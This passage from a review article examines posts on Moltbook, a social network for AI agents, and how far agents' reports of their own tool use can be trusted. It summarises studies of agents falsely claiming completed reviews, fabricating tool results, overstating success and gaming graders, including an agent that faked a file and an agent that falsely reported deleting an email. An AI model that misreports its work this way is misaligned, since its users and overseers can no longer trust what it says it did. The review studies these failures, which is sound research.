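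Ning Li also estimated how fast human influence fades as agents reply to each other, using 267 threads in which comments had replies. In threads that irregular accounts started, the first post averaged 119 words, the comments under it 65, and the replies to those comments 16. Fitting an exponential curve gave a half-life of 0.58 reply levels, compared with 0.72 for threads from regular accounts. These estimates are based on text length, and replies are usually shorter than posts whoever starts the thread, so they don't establish that an operator's plug for a tool would rarely get past the first replies. In threads from regular accounts, average length went from 67 words to 68 and then fell to 38, which isn't exponential decay. Ning Li did not check whether particular tools kept coming up from one level to the next.

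### What remains if nobody can attribute a post

*The Moltbook Illusion* reports that the Network Contagion Research Institute examined about 47,000 posts from Moltbook's first three days and called their authorship "fundamentally ambiguous". People can influence posts in several ways that the site's design can't prevent. If an operator dictates a sentence identical to one the agent would have written alone, no analysis of the text can tell the two apart.

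Ning Li objects that the institute treats a difficulty as a conclusion. But the timing method doesn't attribute single posts either, because it classifies whole accounts. An account with a perfect posting rhythm can still publish one dictated advertisement. On both views, someone who reads that an agent uses the calendar skill can't be sure whose claim it is.

The two sides disagree more about populations of accounts. If timing carries at least some information about human direction, comparing groups of accounts is reasonable. If mentions of a new skill came almost entirely from accounts that post at irregular times, that would suggest that operators or scripts were responsible, while equal rates among regular and irregular accounts would make this less likely. Someone who rejects the timing method can still use facts that don't depend on authorship, such as how many posts are copies of others,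 or how posting changed when the site changed its rules.

Ning Li proposes experiments with agents of known origin, which would allow stronger conclusions. For example, volunteer operators might share records showing that they dictated 30% of their agents' posts about tools. If these volunteers were typical, operators would have dictated about 300 of every 1,000 such posts, though it would not be possible to tell which ones.

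### Templates, bulk accounts and promotion

The most common post template on Moltbook creates, or "mints", units of a cryptocurrency token. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, such posts made up 64.1% of the 831,889 posts in general, the largest submolt. That is about 533,000 posts, or 41% of all the posts they collected. Their example includes the token name "claw", so a loose search for posts about OpenClaw could pick up large numbers of them.

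The number of these posts in a dataset depends on when researchers collect it. Chen and colleagues collected posts on 9 February and again on 16 February. Between those dates, Moltbook deleted 57,093 of the posts they had collected, and 87% of the deleted posts matched the researchers' spam keywords. Of the posts written on 9 February, 89% were gone a week later.

A few accounts can also produce much of what is counted. *The Moltbook Illusion* reports that four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, or 32% of the 405,707 that Ning Li had collected by 5 February. Nearly all of them dated from that day, and the four accounts' share then fell to 0.5%. When more than one of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which suggests a shared script. Their comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, so a filter for repeated text might have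 missed them.

If researchers count accounts instead of comments, these four can contribute at most four mentions, but someone who runs many accounts can still inflate the count. Ning Li found that 6,823 of the first 22,020 accounts had the same basic name as at least two others, including 167 called coalition_node with different endings. Some of these matches are probably coincidence, since 125 were variants of "Gpt".

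It is unclear how many people run large numbers of agents. The security firm Wiz found about 17,000 people behind 1.5 million registered accounts, an average of 88 each. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99.99% of the 106,916 X accounts linked to agents had exactly one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. The figures cover different accounts, because most registered agents have no verified owner. One person can also open several X accounts.

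Promotion gives people a reason to praise a tool whether or not their own agents use it. Ning Li found strong signs of promotion in 21.8% of posts, 27.8% of the comments directly under them and 7.2% of the replies to those comments. The rate may be lower in replies because advertisers prefer the places where most readers look, or because advertisements give other agents little to discuss. Zerhoudi and colleagues extracted 971,325 links, of which 48.4% led to ClawHub, the skill marketplace. Four fifths of all links were in comments, in a pattern that the researchers attribute to automated spam. With so much promotion and spam, a link to a ClawHub skill is weak evidence that the account has even installed the skill, although it looks like a user's recommendation.

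### Words from training and from the post above

Agents can also name the same tools because their models learned similar habits in training. Zerhoudi and colleagues tracked agents' behavior through six changes to Moltbook's instructions. The volume of posts changed quickly, but the flattering tone and uniform vocabulary did not, so the researchers attribute the tone and vocabulary to the models. The operators' standing instructions are another possible source, since none of the six changes altered them.

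AI and technology was the most common topic in 79.7% of the site's 863 submolts with enough posts to analyze, including those named for philosophy and security. An agent in a philosophy submolt may mention a vector database because it tends to use technical examples rather than because it has one.

Replies can pick up words from the post above them. Of the comments that Zerhoudi and colleagues classed as being about technology, 61.7% were under technology posts, although technology made up only 20.7% of all posts and comments. But comments shared very few words with the posts above them. The number of distinct words found in both texts, divided by the number found in at least one, averaged 3.2% in one part of the paper and 0.69% in another. The researchers take this low overlap as evidence that comments don't respond to posts.

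A reply can count as a mention of a tool even if the tool's name is the only word it shares with the original post. For example, if a post about FFmpeg has 100 different words, a reply has 30, and only "FFmpeg" appears in both, the overlap is 1 in 129 distinct words, or 0.8%. Such replies could inflate any count that includes comments, but they would not affect the study that calculated reproduction numbers for capabilities, which searched only posts.

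### Do agents learn from what they read?

If agents learned skills from each other's posts, an increase in mentions could be a sign of growing ability. Chen and colleagues argue that Moltbook is part of a learning cycle in which agents gain skills at work, share them through marketplaces and discuss them on the site. They classed 14.8% of posts from the first eleven days as procedural, which covers tutorials and accounts of building something. The share was 18.3% from 10 to 16 February. Procedural posts from the first eleven days drew an average of 47.5 comments, more than any other type.

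The share of procedural posts rose even though their number dropped from about 2,500 a day to 600, because other posts fell even faster. The category is also loose because its keywords include "built", "guide" and "how", and "how" can appear in almost any post. Comments are weak evidence of learning too, since 93% responded directly to the post and few led to an exchange in which one agent might help another install something. Chen and colleagues say they can't measure whether agents learned anything. The procedural posts they reproduce describe learning by doing. In one, an agent explains a loop that runs every 15 minutes, takes the next item from a plan and works on it.

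In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) looked for signs that agents change what they write. Each time an agent commented on a post, they compared that post with the agent's own 20 posts before the comment and 20 after it. The later posts were as likely to be less similar to it than the earlier ones as they were to be more similar. The results were much the same for randomly chosen posts on which the agent had not commented. Upvotes had no visible effect either, because an agent's next ten posts did not become more like whichever of its last ten had scored best. Li and colleagues conclude that agents interact without influencing each other.

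*Form Without Function* adds that 91.4% of post authors never commented in their own threads, so an agent that asked how to set up a tool would rarely have got an answer from the post's author. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found that half of first comments arrived within a minute, which they consider too fast for reading and writing. This evidence is less convincing, because a language model can read a post and write a comment in seconds.

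None of these studies observed whether agents acquired skills. Li and colleagues used a model that turns each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning. An agent could read about the calendar skill, install it that afternoon and keep posting about philosophy, and its similarity scores would hardly change. An average near zero could also hide a few agents that learned a lot. But if reading about a subject doesn't lead agents to write about it, mentions are a poor way to detect learning, and a rise in mentions probably has another cause.

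### Similar agents join the same communities

One cause is that agents with the same interests gather in the same places. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* covers 42 submolts over 18 weeks. Posts became significantly more alike in 12 of them, but agents that were active for at least ten weeks did not become more alike. Newcomers' first posts were already more similar to the submolt they joined than to another chosen at random, with average similarities of 0.47 and 0.34 on a scale where 1 means identical. Agents that wrote in a submolt's usual style also stayed slightly longer, 3.7 weeks on average compared with 3.4.

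When agents that already have a skill join a community, it can look like the skill is spreading. Suppose 5 of the 20 agents in a submolt about payments mention a certain payment skill. In March, 30 more agents join that already have the skill, and all of them mention it. The number of agents that mention it rises from 5 to 35, although none of them learned it from another. It would be a mistake to conclude that the skill spread between agents, even though all 30 newcomers may well use it.

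The evidence for selection does not rule out instant imitation, though. An agent can read a submolt before it posts there, and language models easily imitate text in their input, so a newcomer's first post might resemble the others because the agent copied their style. The lack of change among long-term members is good evidence only against slow adaptation. The researchers checked whether agents' public profiles explained the match, but the profiles accounted for only 5.6% of the variation. The agents' standing instructions, which the researchers could not see, may explain more.

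### Who posts and who does not

The group of agents that post has changed a lot since the launch. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia counted roughly 185,000 active agents up to 6 October 2026, of which about 124,000 were active in the busiest week of the launch. The weekly number then fell to less than a tenth of that peak. By October, only a few tens of new agents were becoming active each day.

This decline alone could reduce mentions of a skill, and the remaining agents may be unusual. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents went back to their main work as the novelty faded. If so, some of the agents that use tools most may have been among the first to disappear from the data.

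The 184,909 active agents are about 12% of the 1.5 million registered accounts that De Marzo, Marin and Garcia cite, and about 6% of the 2.9 million that Moltbook listed in June. Many of the other accounts may never have been run by a working agent, so neither percentage is the share of real agents that post.

### Use without mention

Some agents use tools without mentioning them because their work is confidential. A law firm might have good reasons to keep an agent that searches case files off Moltbook, where Zerhoudi and colleagues found access keys and other login details in public posts. Mention counts are therefore likely to underrepresent the tools companies use, such as payroll systems and internal databases, compared with the tools hobbyists use.

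Other tools are too ordinary to discuss. An agent has to call a tool to publish a post on Moltbook, but it has little reason to mention that tool in the post. The site's suggested topics also favor tricky problems over routine work. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) grouped the titles of 106,136 early posts into six themes. One theme was tools and infrastructure, but the discussion was concentrated on identity and consciousness.

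Mentions of a tool can fall even as more agents use it. Suppose that 100 agents start using a new search tool in March, and 30 of them post about it that week because it is new. By June, 2,000 agents use it every day, but only ten mention it in a week.

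## How accurate are agents' reports of what they have done?

A post such as "I used the calendar skill to book all of this week's meetings" reports an action. Agents write similar reports at the end of ordinary tasks, when they tell the user which files they changed or which tests they ran. The software often keeps a trace, a record of each tool call and its result, so researchers can check the agent's report against it. Moltbook publishes no traces, so these task reports are the closest available test of whether posts about tool use are accurate. Traces don't depend on how the agent describes its work, though they can also be wrong. *Hearsay* (2026) describes runs in which a small added program reported a failed test as passed, both to the agent and in the trace.

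### OverclaimBench

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduced OverclaimBench, a set of tests for overclaims. An overclaim is a report of work that the agent's own trace shows it did not do, whether or not the agent meant to mislead anyone. For example, an agent that reads 60 of 100 files overclaims if it reports reading all 100, even if the other 40 contained nothing of interest. If it admits that it read only 60, it is not overclaiming, however poor its review.

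In each of the five tasks, the agent reviews a folder of files and writes a one-page brief. Three tasks involve code: a security audit of a billing service (100 files), a review of infrastructure settings (100 files) and a decision on whether to release payments software (221 files). Of the other two, one involves 240 mathematical proofs and the other 519 planning documents from a software team. Each folder was small enough for every proprietary model to process at once. The prompt asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review, which gave it an obvious place to disclose that it had left some files unread.

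The researchers tested eight proprietary models in their makers' command-line software and four open-weight models, which anyone can download, in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks. In total, there were 1,140 runs.

A file counted as touched if the agent's tools returned at least one line that appeared in no other file. This rule is generous, since one line of a 500-line file was enough. Files read by subagents (helpers that the main agent can start) also counted. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the agent's final message and saved brief with the list of touched files, and sorted the incomplete runs into those that admitted the gap, those that did not mention it and those that explicitly claimed a full review.

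Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9%. They admitted this in 152 of these incomplete runs, did not mention it in 213 and falsely claimed a full review in 409, or 52.8% of them. Smyth and colleagues call the last two groups misleading, and together they make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs.

| Model | Touched every file | Admitted the gap | Left it out | Falsely claimed a full review | Full-review claims that could be true, at most |
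|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 52% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 55% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 69% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (40 runs) | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 56% |
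| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 44% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 51% |
| All | 366 | 152 | 213 | 409 | 47% |

The last column is calculated from the counts. The judge's categories don't show how many of the 366 complete runs claimed a full review. If all of them did, 366 of 775 claims (366 + 409) were true, or 47%. If some did not, the share is lower. It is also lower if a full review means reading every distinctive line, which agents did in only 19.3% of runs, about 220. By that standard, at most 220 of 629 claims (220 + 409) were true, or 35%.

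These percentages are positive predictive values, so they depend on how often agents finish the work as well as on how they report it. Let p be the share of runs that are complete and q the share of incomplete runs that claim to be complete. If every complete run also claims to be, then

share of claims that are true = p / (p + q(1 − p))

With p = 0.321 and q = 0.528, 47% of the agents' claims would be true. If the same agents finished an easier task 90% of the time and q did not change, 94% would be true. A model with a strong tendency to overclaim can therefore still write mostly true reports about easy work.

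### What the false claims concealed

Smyth and colleagues planted between one and four defects in each folder, such as a billing service that stored full payment-card numbers. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when their tools had returned all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% when any of those lines were missing. Runs that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for runs that touched every file. Runs that admitted a gap missed the most, at 76.8%, but anyone who read the admission would know that the review was unfinished.

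An agent that opens a file has not necessarily checked it. In a separate test, the researchers gave a model a faulty proof and asked it to sign the proof off. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form, certified the proof and claimed to have checked it line by line. Comparing the report with the trace would not reveal the mistake, because the trace would show that the model had read the file.

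Another experiment required subagents in 600 runs and prohibited them in 600 others. With subagents, the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195, but the share of those that were misleading about their gaps rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The researchers conclude that delegation improves coverage without improving honesty. Still, the total number of misleading reports fell from about 276 to 183, because more of the reviews were complete.

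The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler folders had not reliably produced the behavior, and they warn against applying their rates to agents' work in general. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or Anthropic's models as a group.

How often a model misreports its work can vary widely between benchmarks. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents everyday jobs in simulated email, shopping and music apps, with complications such as a conflicting order from an authority or a corrupted file. A judge model compared each agent's reports with its trace. Among the runs the judge could decide, it found misleading reports in 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 15.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of 472 for Claude Opus 5. On OverclaimBench, however, Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed a full review in 36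 of 100 runs. The benchmarks differ in their tasks and in how they judge reports, so the gap could have several causes. Whatever the cause, knowing which model wrote a post would not be enough to judge how far to trust it.

### Reports of tool calls that never happened

The agents in OverclaimBench usually did some of the work they reported. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) looked at agents that reported a tool's results without running any tool. The agents in this study answered questions and carried out requests with simulated tools for weather, calendars, medical records and shopping.

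A run counts as fabricated if the agent got no output from any tool but its final answer still claims an action or result that required a tool, such as today's temperature in Mumbai. Empty answers, placeholders, refusals and statements of intent, such as a promise to check, don't count. The rates below come from runs in which Gurram also replaced one value in the agent's first tool call, if there was one, with a wrong value.

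| Model | Runs | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B | 200 | 42.5% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 200 | 38.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 200 | 18.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50 | 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 200 | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 200 | 14.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 200 | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 200 | 10.5% |
| o3-mini | 50 | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 200 | 6.5% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 200 | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 0.0% |
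| Qwen2.5-7B | 200 | 0.0% |

All 13 models are old by the standards of late 2026, and much of the fabrication came from the harness. The proprietary models completed no tool call in 469 of these runs. In 462 of them, the model wrote a tool call together with a final answer, filling in the result it expected, and the harness accepted the answer and ended the run before the call could execute. A harness that paused the model after each call would have prevented this. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs here but in 93.5% when it used its built-in format for tool calls. The rates therefore apply only to particular pairings of model and harness, and can't be transferred to the OpenClaw agents on Moltbook.

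Gurram also ran a pilot to check whether agents fabricate only because the tools are simulated. Four OpenAI models did the same 80 tasks twice, once with simulated tools and once with real ones, including web search and a Python interpreter. They fabricated in 13.8% of the simulated runs and 11.6% of the real ones. The difference was within the margin of ten percentage points Gurram had set in advance, but that margin is wide for a rate of about 13%. GPT-4.1 on its own did not meet the margin, and its rate was 8.8 points lower with real tools. The pilot used different tasks from the main study, so it supports only the conclusion that fabrication also happens with real tools.

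The rule's validation is provisional, because Gurram has so far compared it only with the verdicts of other language models, not with human labels. The main judge model also flagged 96.4% of the runs that the rule flagged. But the rule caught only 66.3% of the runs that the judge flagged, so the rates in the table are probably too low.

People can also miss fabrication when they see only the text. Three annotators marked 100 answers as correct or incorrect using short descriptions of the tasks. Gurram's checking program, which uses the traces, could assess 85 of the answers and disagreed with the annotators' majority on 18. In eight of those 18, the agent described a plausible result without running any tool. Simple word matching did worse, rating Gemini-2.0-Flash correct on 63.4% of a set of tasks, compared with 5.6% for the checking program, because the model's answers contained the right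 city or event name. A keyword search of Moltbook posts has the same weakness, since an invented account of using a tool contains the tool's name just as a true one does.

### False reports in ordinary work

The problem also occurs outside tests. In April 2025, the research organization Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model claimed to have used tools, for instance to run code, when it had not. AI companies now look for such claims and publish the results in system cards, their reports on a model's tests and risks. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores false claims of having completed a task in its cards for the Claude 5 models, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviors in coding traffic. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

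*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. The researchers used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to something it did. Of these, 22.58% involved inaccurate self-reporting. In a typical case, an agent said that a deployment had succeeded, and the developer's next message showed that it hadn't.

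The 23% is a share of episodes, not of sessions. Even if each of these roughly 3,640 episodes had happened in a different session, they would cover no more than 18% of sessions. But the method misses every false report that the developer either didn't notice or fixed without comment.

Tang and colleagues found that inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. But the number of episodes per developer message fell over the same period, so false reports may not have become more common. When the researchers analyzed code-editor agents and command-line agents separately, the increase in share was not statistically significant in either group.

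*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared work reports with their traces instead of relying on complaints. The study used a random sample of 435 reports from SWE-chat, one of the two datasets that Tang and colleagues used. In 162 reports (37.24%), at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence. The rate per claim is lower because a report contains several claims. The published accuracy figures for the study's automatic detector imply that about 480 of 2,356 claims, or one in five, were unfaithful. The rate per claim may be more useful for a short post that makes a single claim, though it still comes from coding work.

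Yang and colleagues examined 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated its success. For example, one agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong place and reported "Done". Only 3.8% of the claims misreported whether or when an action happened, or what it changed. This suggests that when an agent says it fixed a website with a certain tool, it is more likely to be wrong about the website being fixed than about having used the tool. But users notice a broken website more easily than a missing tool call, so false claims about actions may be underrepresented in the sample.

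Reports also leave out most of what agents do. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared final reports with traces in 5,115 SWE-chat sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions, so the absence of a tool from a report is very weak evidence that the agent didn't use it. Agents sometimes fail to report even when explicitly instructed to. In one setup in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), software stopped a run whenever the agent failed to give a required progress marker. Missing markers ended 22.7% of runs, while premature claims of completion ended 1.6%.

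Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked claims by hand and found some with no matching action. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had only searched through the test files. Another reported creating a pull request, a formal proposal to change a project's code, but its trace contained no command that would create one. The researchers also calculated that 35.3% of all claims were unsupported, but they draw no conclusions from that number because the model that judged most of these claims agreed poorly with human judgments.

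They also found that when an agent had stated a plan, the more it departed from that plan, the more its final report tended to resemble the plan instead of its actions. For example, an agent that planned to use the calendar skill, found it broken and sent emails instead might still mention the skill in its report.

### Why might agents overclaim?

Smyth and colleagues offer two possible explanations, both about how companies train models. The first is that training rewards the appearance of success. Developers have a model attempt tasks and reward the attempts that a grader scores highly. If the grader can't tell whether the agent did the work, a convincing report of unfinished work can score as high as a true report of finished work, and admitting that the work is unfinished may score lower. Researchers call this specification gaming, because the model meets the measure of success without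 achieving the purpose of the task.

OpenAI gave this kind of explanation for o3, whose graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. A case in Zhang and colleagues' study shows how easily such a reward could arise. Agents had to forward a return label for a cabinet, but the file was unreadable. One agent told the user. Another created a text file with the original file's name, sent it and reported that it had forwarded the printable label. The second agent scored higher for task completion.

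The second explanation is goal misgeneralization, in which a model learns a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended one. Suppose every training task was short enough for the agent to finish. No grader would ever have rewarded a false report, but finishing the work and reporting it finished would always go together, so training could not teach the model which one mattered. The difference would appear only when the agent was given a long and tedious job.

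A developer could begin to distinguish between the explanations by searching its training records for false reports that were rewarded. Finding many would support the first explanation, and finding almost none would support the second. Experiments would provide stronger evidence. A developer could train two copies of a model on the same long tasks, with one grader that reads only the final report and another that also checks the trace. If the first explanation is right, the copy graded only on its final reports should overclaim more. To test the second, the developer could train one copy only on tasks that are easy to finish and another on a mix that includes some that can't be finished, with rewards for admitting what remains undone, and then compare their reports on new, long tasks. Smyth and colleagues did not test either explanation.

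In an attempt to fix o3, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still falsely claimed a full review in 48.4% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs, and 93.6% of the incomplete runs were misleading. These results don't show whether the training helped, because nobody ran the same models without it. Training a model to admit that a task is impossible may also not teach it to admit that it left 40 files unread.

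Some false reports can be explained without rewards or goals. In Gurram's study, the harness ended runs before the tools could respond. A main agent may also repeat a subagent's mistake, or take a successful command as proof that the whole job worked.

### From task reports to Moltbook posts

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week study in which twenty researchers tried to provoke failures in a group of OpenClaw agents with email accounts and access to their own servers. One researcher asked Ash, an agent that belonged to someone else, to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it reset its local email setup and claimed that the secret was gone. Its owner could still see the message on the email provider's website. The false report also appeared on Moltbook.

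The next day, the owner asked Ash to summarize the previous day and post about it. Ash's Moltbook post said "Nuclear options work". Another agent then listed Ash as an offender for having "accessed and deleted confidential information", repeating the claim of a deletion that never happened. The researchers were looking for failures, not measuring how common they are, so the case shows only that a false task report can reach Moltbook and spread.

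Errors that occur before an agent starts writing should appear in its posts as well as in its messages to its operator. For example, an agent can misread a tool's output or wrongly assume that a booking went through. Posts are probably also more reliable about which tools an agent used than about whether it succeeded with them. "I loaded the calendar skill" is a safer claim than "I fixed my human's schedule", and claims with words such as "all" and "every" deserve extra suspicion.

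The rates for task reports don't apply to Moltbook posts. A task report goes to a user who may act on it and complain if it is wrong. Readers of a Moltbook post are mostly strangers and other agents, who can't check the author's calendar. No grader scores the post, although habits from training may persist without one. Upvotes are a poor substitute, since Li, Li and Zhou found no sign that agents adjusted later posts to match their most popular ones.

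Many posts are not based on any task, or describe work done days earlier. In OverclaimBench, the agent still had the trace of its work in context when it wrote the report. An agent that posts in a later session may have only a few notes in a memory file, which leaves more room for error. Operators' standing instructions also influence what agents post. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), these instructions can include beliefs and posting rules. An agent told to sound like an expert has a reason to exaggerate that a coding agent at work may not have.

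It is therefore hard to say whether posts are more or less accurate than task reports. Booking one meeting is much easier than reviewing 519 documents, so by the formula above, most claims of success at small jobs like this could be true even if agents overclaimed as readily as they did in OverclaimBench. But agents may prefer to post about unusual tasks, where success is less common. Some posts also make general claims, such as "I am good at scheduling", which would be hard to verify even with a complete trace of one task.

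## Do agents' descriptions of themselves predict how they behave?

Agents can describe themselves in at least three ways, and each needs a different check. "I am careful" describes a trait, which should show in many kinds of situations. "I can trade" describes an ability, which depends on the agent's tools and permissions as well as its model. "I will solve this" is a forecast, which anyone who sees the result can check.

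Most studies of traits report a correlation coefficient, r. It is 1 if self-descriptions and behavior rise and fall together perfectly, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one falls exactly as the other rises.

### A questionnaire written for language models

Earlier studies mostly gave models personality questionnaires written for people, and the answers predicted behavior poorly. This may be because human traits such as extraversion are the wrong categories for language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this explanation by asking models about tendencies on which they differ, such as flattering users, refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers.

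The initial questionnaire covered 12 such tendencies with 300 items, of which 240 were statements that a model rated on a five-point scale and 60 were short scenarios with four options. Each of 25 models, from 17 developers, answered every item 30 times in separate conversations. Contreras then used factor analysis, which finds groups of statements that respondents tend to answer in related ways, and kept 100 statements in five scales.

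The scales were very reliable. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well the answers within a scale agree, was at least .93 out of a maximum of 1 for each scale. Models' scores hardly changed between runs, and the same five scales emerged from each half of the data.

To compare the scores with behavior, Contreras gave every model 20 everyday prompts, five times each. Three AI judges rated all 2,500 responses, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

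| Scale | A high score means that the model | Self-report and people | Self-report and AI judges | People and AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | adapts to the user and engages | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | stays in scope and withholds judgment | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | is cautious and refuses unclear requests | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | is original and opinionated | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
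| Verbosity | adds preambles, disclaimers and offers | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Mean | | .09 | .13 | .51 |

People and AI judges agreed fairly well about how the models behaved, but the models' self-descriptions were almost unrelated to people's ratings. Guardedness is the clearest case, because people's ratings of it were the most reliable. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average.

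Verbosity may be an exception, but with only 25 models, its correlation of .40 could be chance. Models' descriptions of their own verbosity also barely predicted how many words they wrote (r = .12). Contreras estimates that noise in the human ratings capped the correlations at .55 to .78, depending on the scale, so noise alone doesn't explain why they averaged .09.

The questionnaire format may explain some of the gap. The statements and the scenarios covered the same 12 tendencies, but how models ranked on one was unrelated to how they ranked on the other (mean r = −.07). A model's description of itself seems to depend a lot on how the question is asked.

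### When AI judges agree with a model's self-description

On responsiveness, self-descriptions matched AI judges' ratings (.53) much better than people's ratings (.18), although both groups rated the same models. A researcher using only AI judges might have concluded that the scale worked.

AI judges and the models they rate may share an idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like, because developers train them in similar ways. A model could describe itself in those terms and write answers that other models rate as helpful, even if people don't find them any more useful. Adding more AI judges wouldn't reveal the problem if they all shared the same idea. Contreras found that the agreement remained after controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks.

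If all three measures reflected one underlying quality, the correlation between self-report and people should have been at least .53 × .59, or about .31. It was .18, but the sample is too small to rule out a single quality. The difference between .53 and .18 was statistically significant (p = .04), without correction for the study's other tests.

The same problem could affect research on Moltbook. Suppose a researcher asks a language model to pick out the skilled agents from their posts. If its choices match the agents' claims, that may only mean the posts sound skilled to a language model. A judge that compares a claim with a trace, as in OverclaimBench, at least has evidence from outside the text.

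### Answers and choices in matched scenarios

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues also tested traits in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (February 2026), but they matched each questionnaire statement to situations where it should apply. They took statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness from psychological questionnaires and rewrote them as statements about giving advice. For example, a statement about putting oneself in another person's shoes became a recommendation to do so. From 155 of these statements, they made 2,262 scenarios, each with one action that fitted the statement and one that went against it.

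The 25 models rated their agreement with the statements and, separately, advised a user in each scenario. A judge model assigned the advice to one of the two actions, and its choices matched the researchers' in all 100 cases they checked. Ten people also chose an action for each scenario. When comparing self-reports with advice, the researchers used only scenarios in which fewer than 70% of people chose the same action, so that an obvious right answer wouldn't hide a model's own tendency.

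Every model rated itself in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the middle of a rating scale may not correspond to a 50% rate of impulsive advice. Stronger evidence against the self-ratings is that they often failed to predict which models gave more impulsive advice than others. However, the study concerns advice, and an agent that advises a user to book a trip at once might still be careful with its own tools.

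### Does a model describe itself or AI assistants in general?

Nearly all models rate themselves as knowledgeable and competent (*Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, 2026), so these ratings can't help anyone choose between them.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to forecast their own behavior in nine evaluations. In one evaluation, they measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when a user objected, and whether the model could predict which subjects it would do this in most. Llama 3.3 70B predicted a rate of 0% for every subject.

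Across all the evaluations, models' forecasts of their own behavior from a general description of the situation had an average correlation of .04 with their actual behavior. Showing the models the exact test questions raised this to .24. But when Blandfort and Pawar showed them the same questions and asked about "capable AI agents in general", the answers predicted each model's behavior about as well (.28). Other models' answers about themselves predicted it slightly better (.35), and the average measured behavior of other models predicted it best (.53).

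The models' answers therefore seem to contain some information about AI assistants as a group but little about how each model differs from the others. Asking about "you" also made the answers more flattering, with models predicting rates of harmful behavior about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Frontier models were not detectably better at describing themselves than smaller ones, though the study could have missed a small improvement.

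A study of habits comes closer to what agents write about tools. In *AgentHabit*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models multiple-choice questions about 23 habits, such as when they search the web, and compared the answers with the models' behavior in 86 everyday tasks. On average, a model's usual answer matched its most common behavior for 50.9% of habits, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. The models ranged from 34.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 69.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Some of the matches may come from knowing what assistants usually do, so random guessing is a low standard.

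### Specific intentions and the same conversation

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that self-descriptions can predict behavior. It argues that earlier studies used questions that were too broad. A specific question would be whether a model intends to turn over cards carefully in the game it is about to play, rather than whether it is cautious. Even in people, broad personality traits rarely correlate with a particular behavior above about .20, while the correlation between intending to do a particular thing and doing it reaches about .47.

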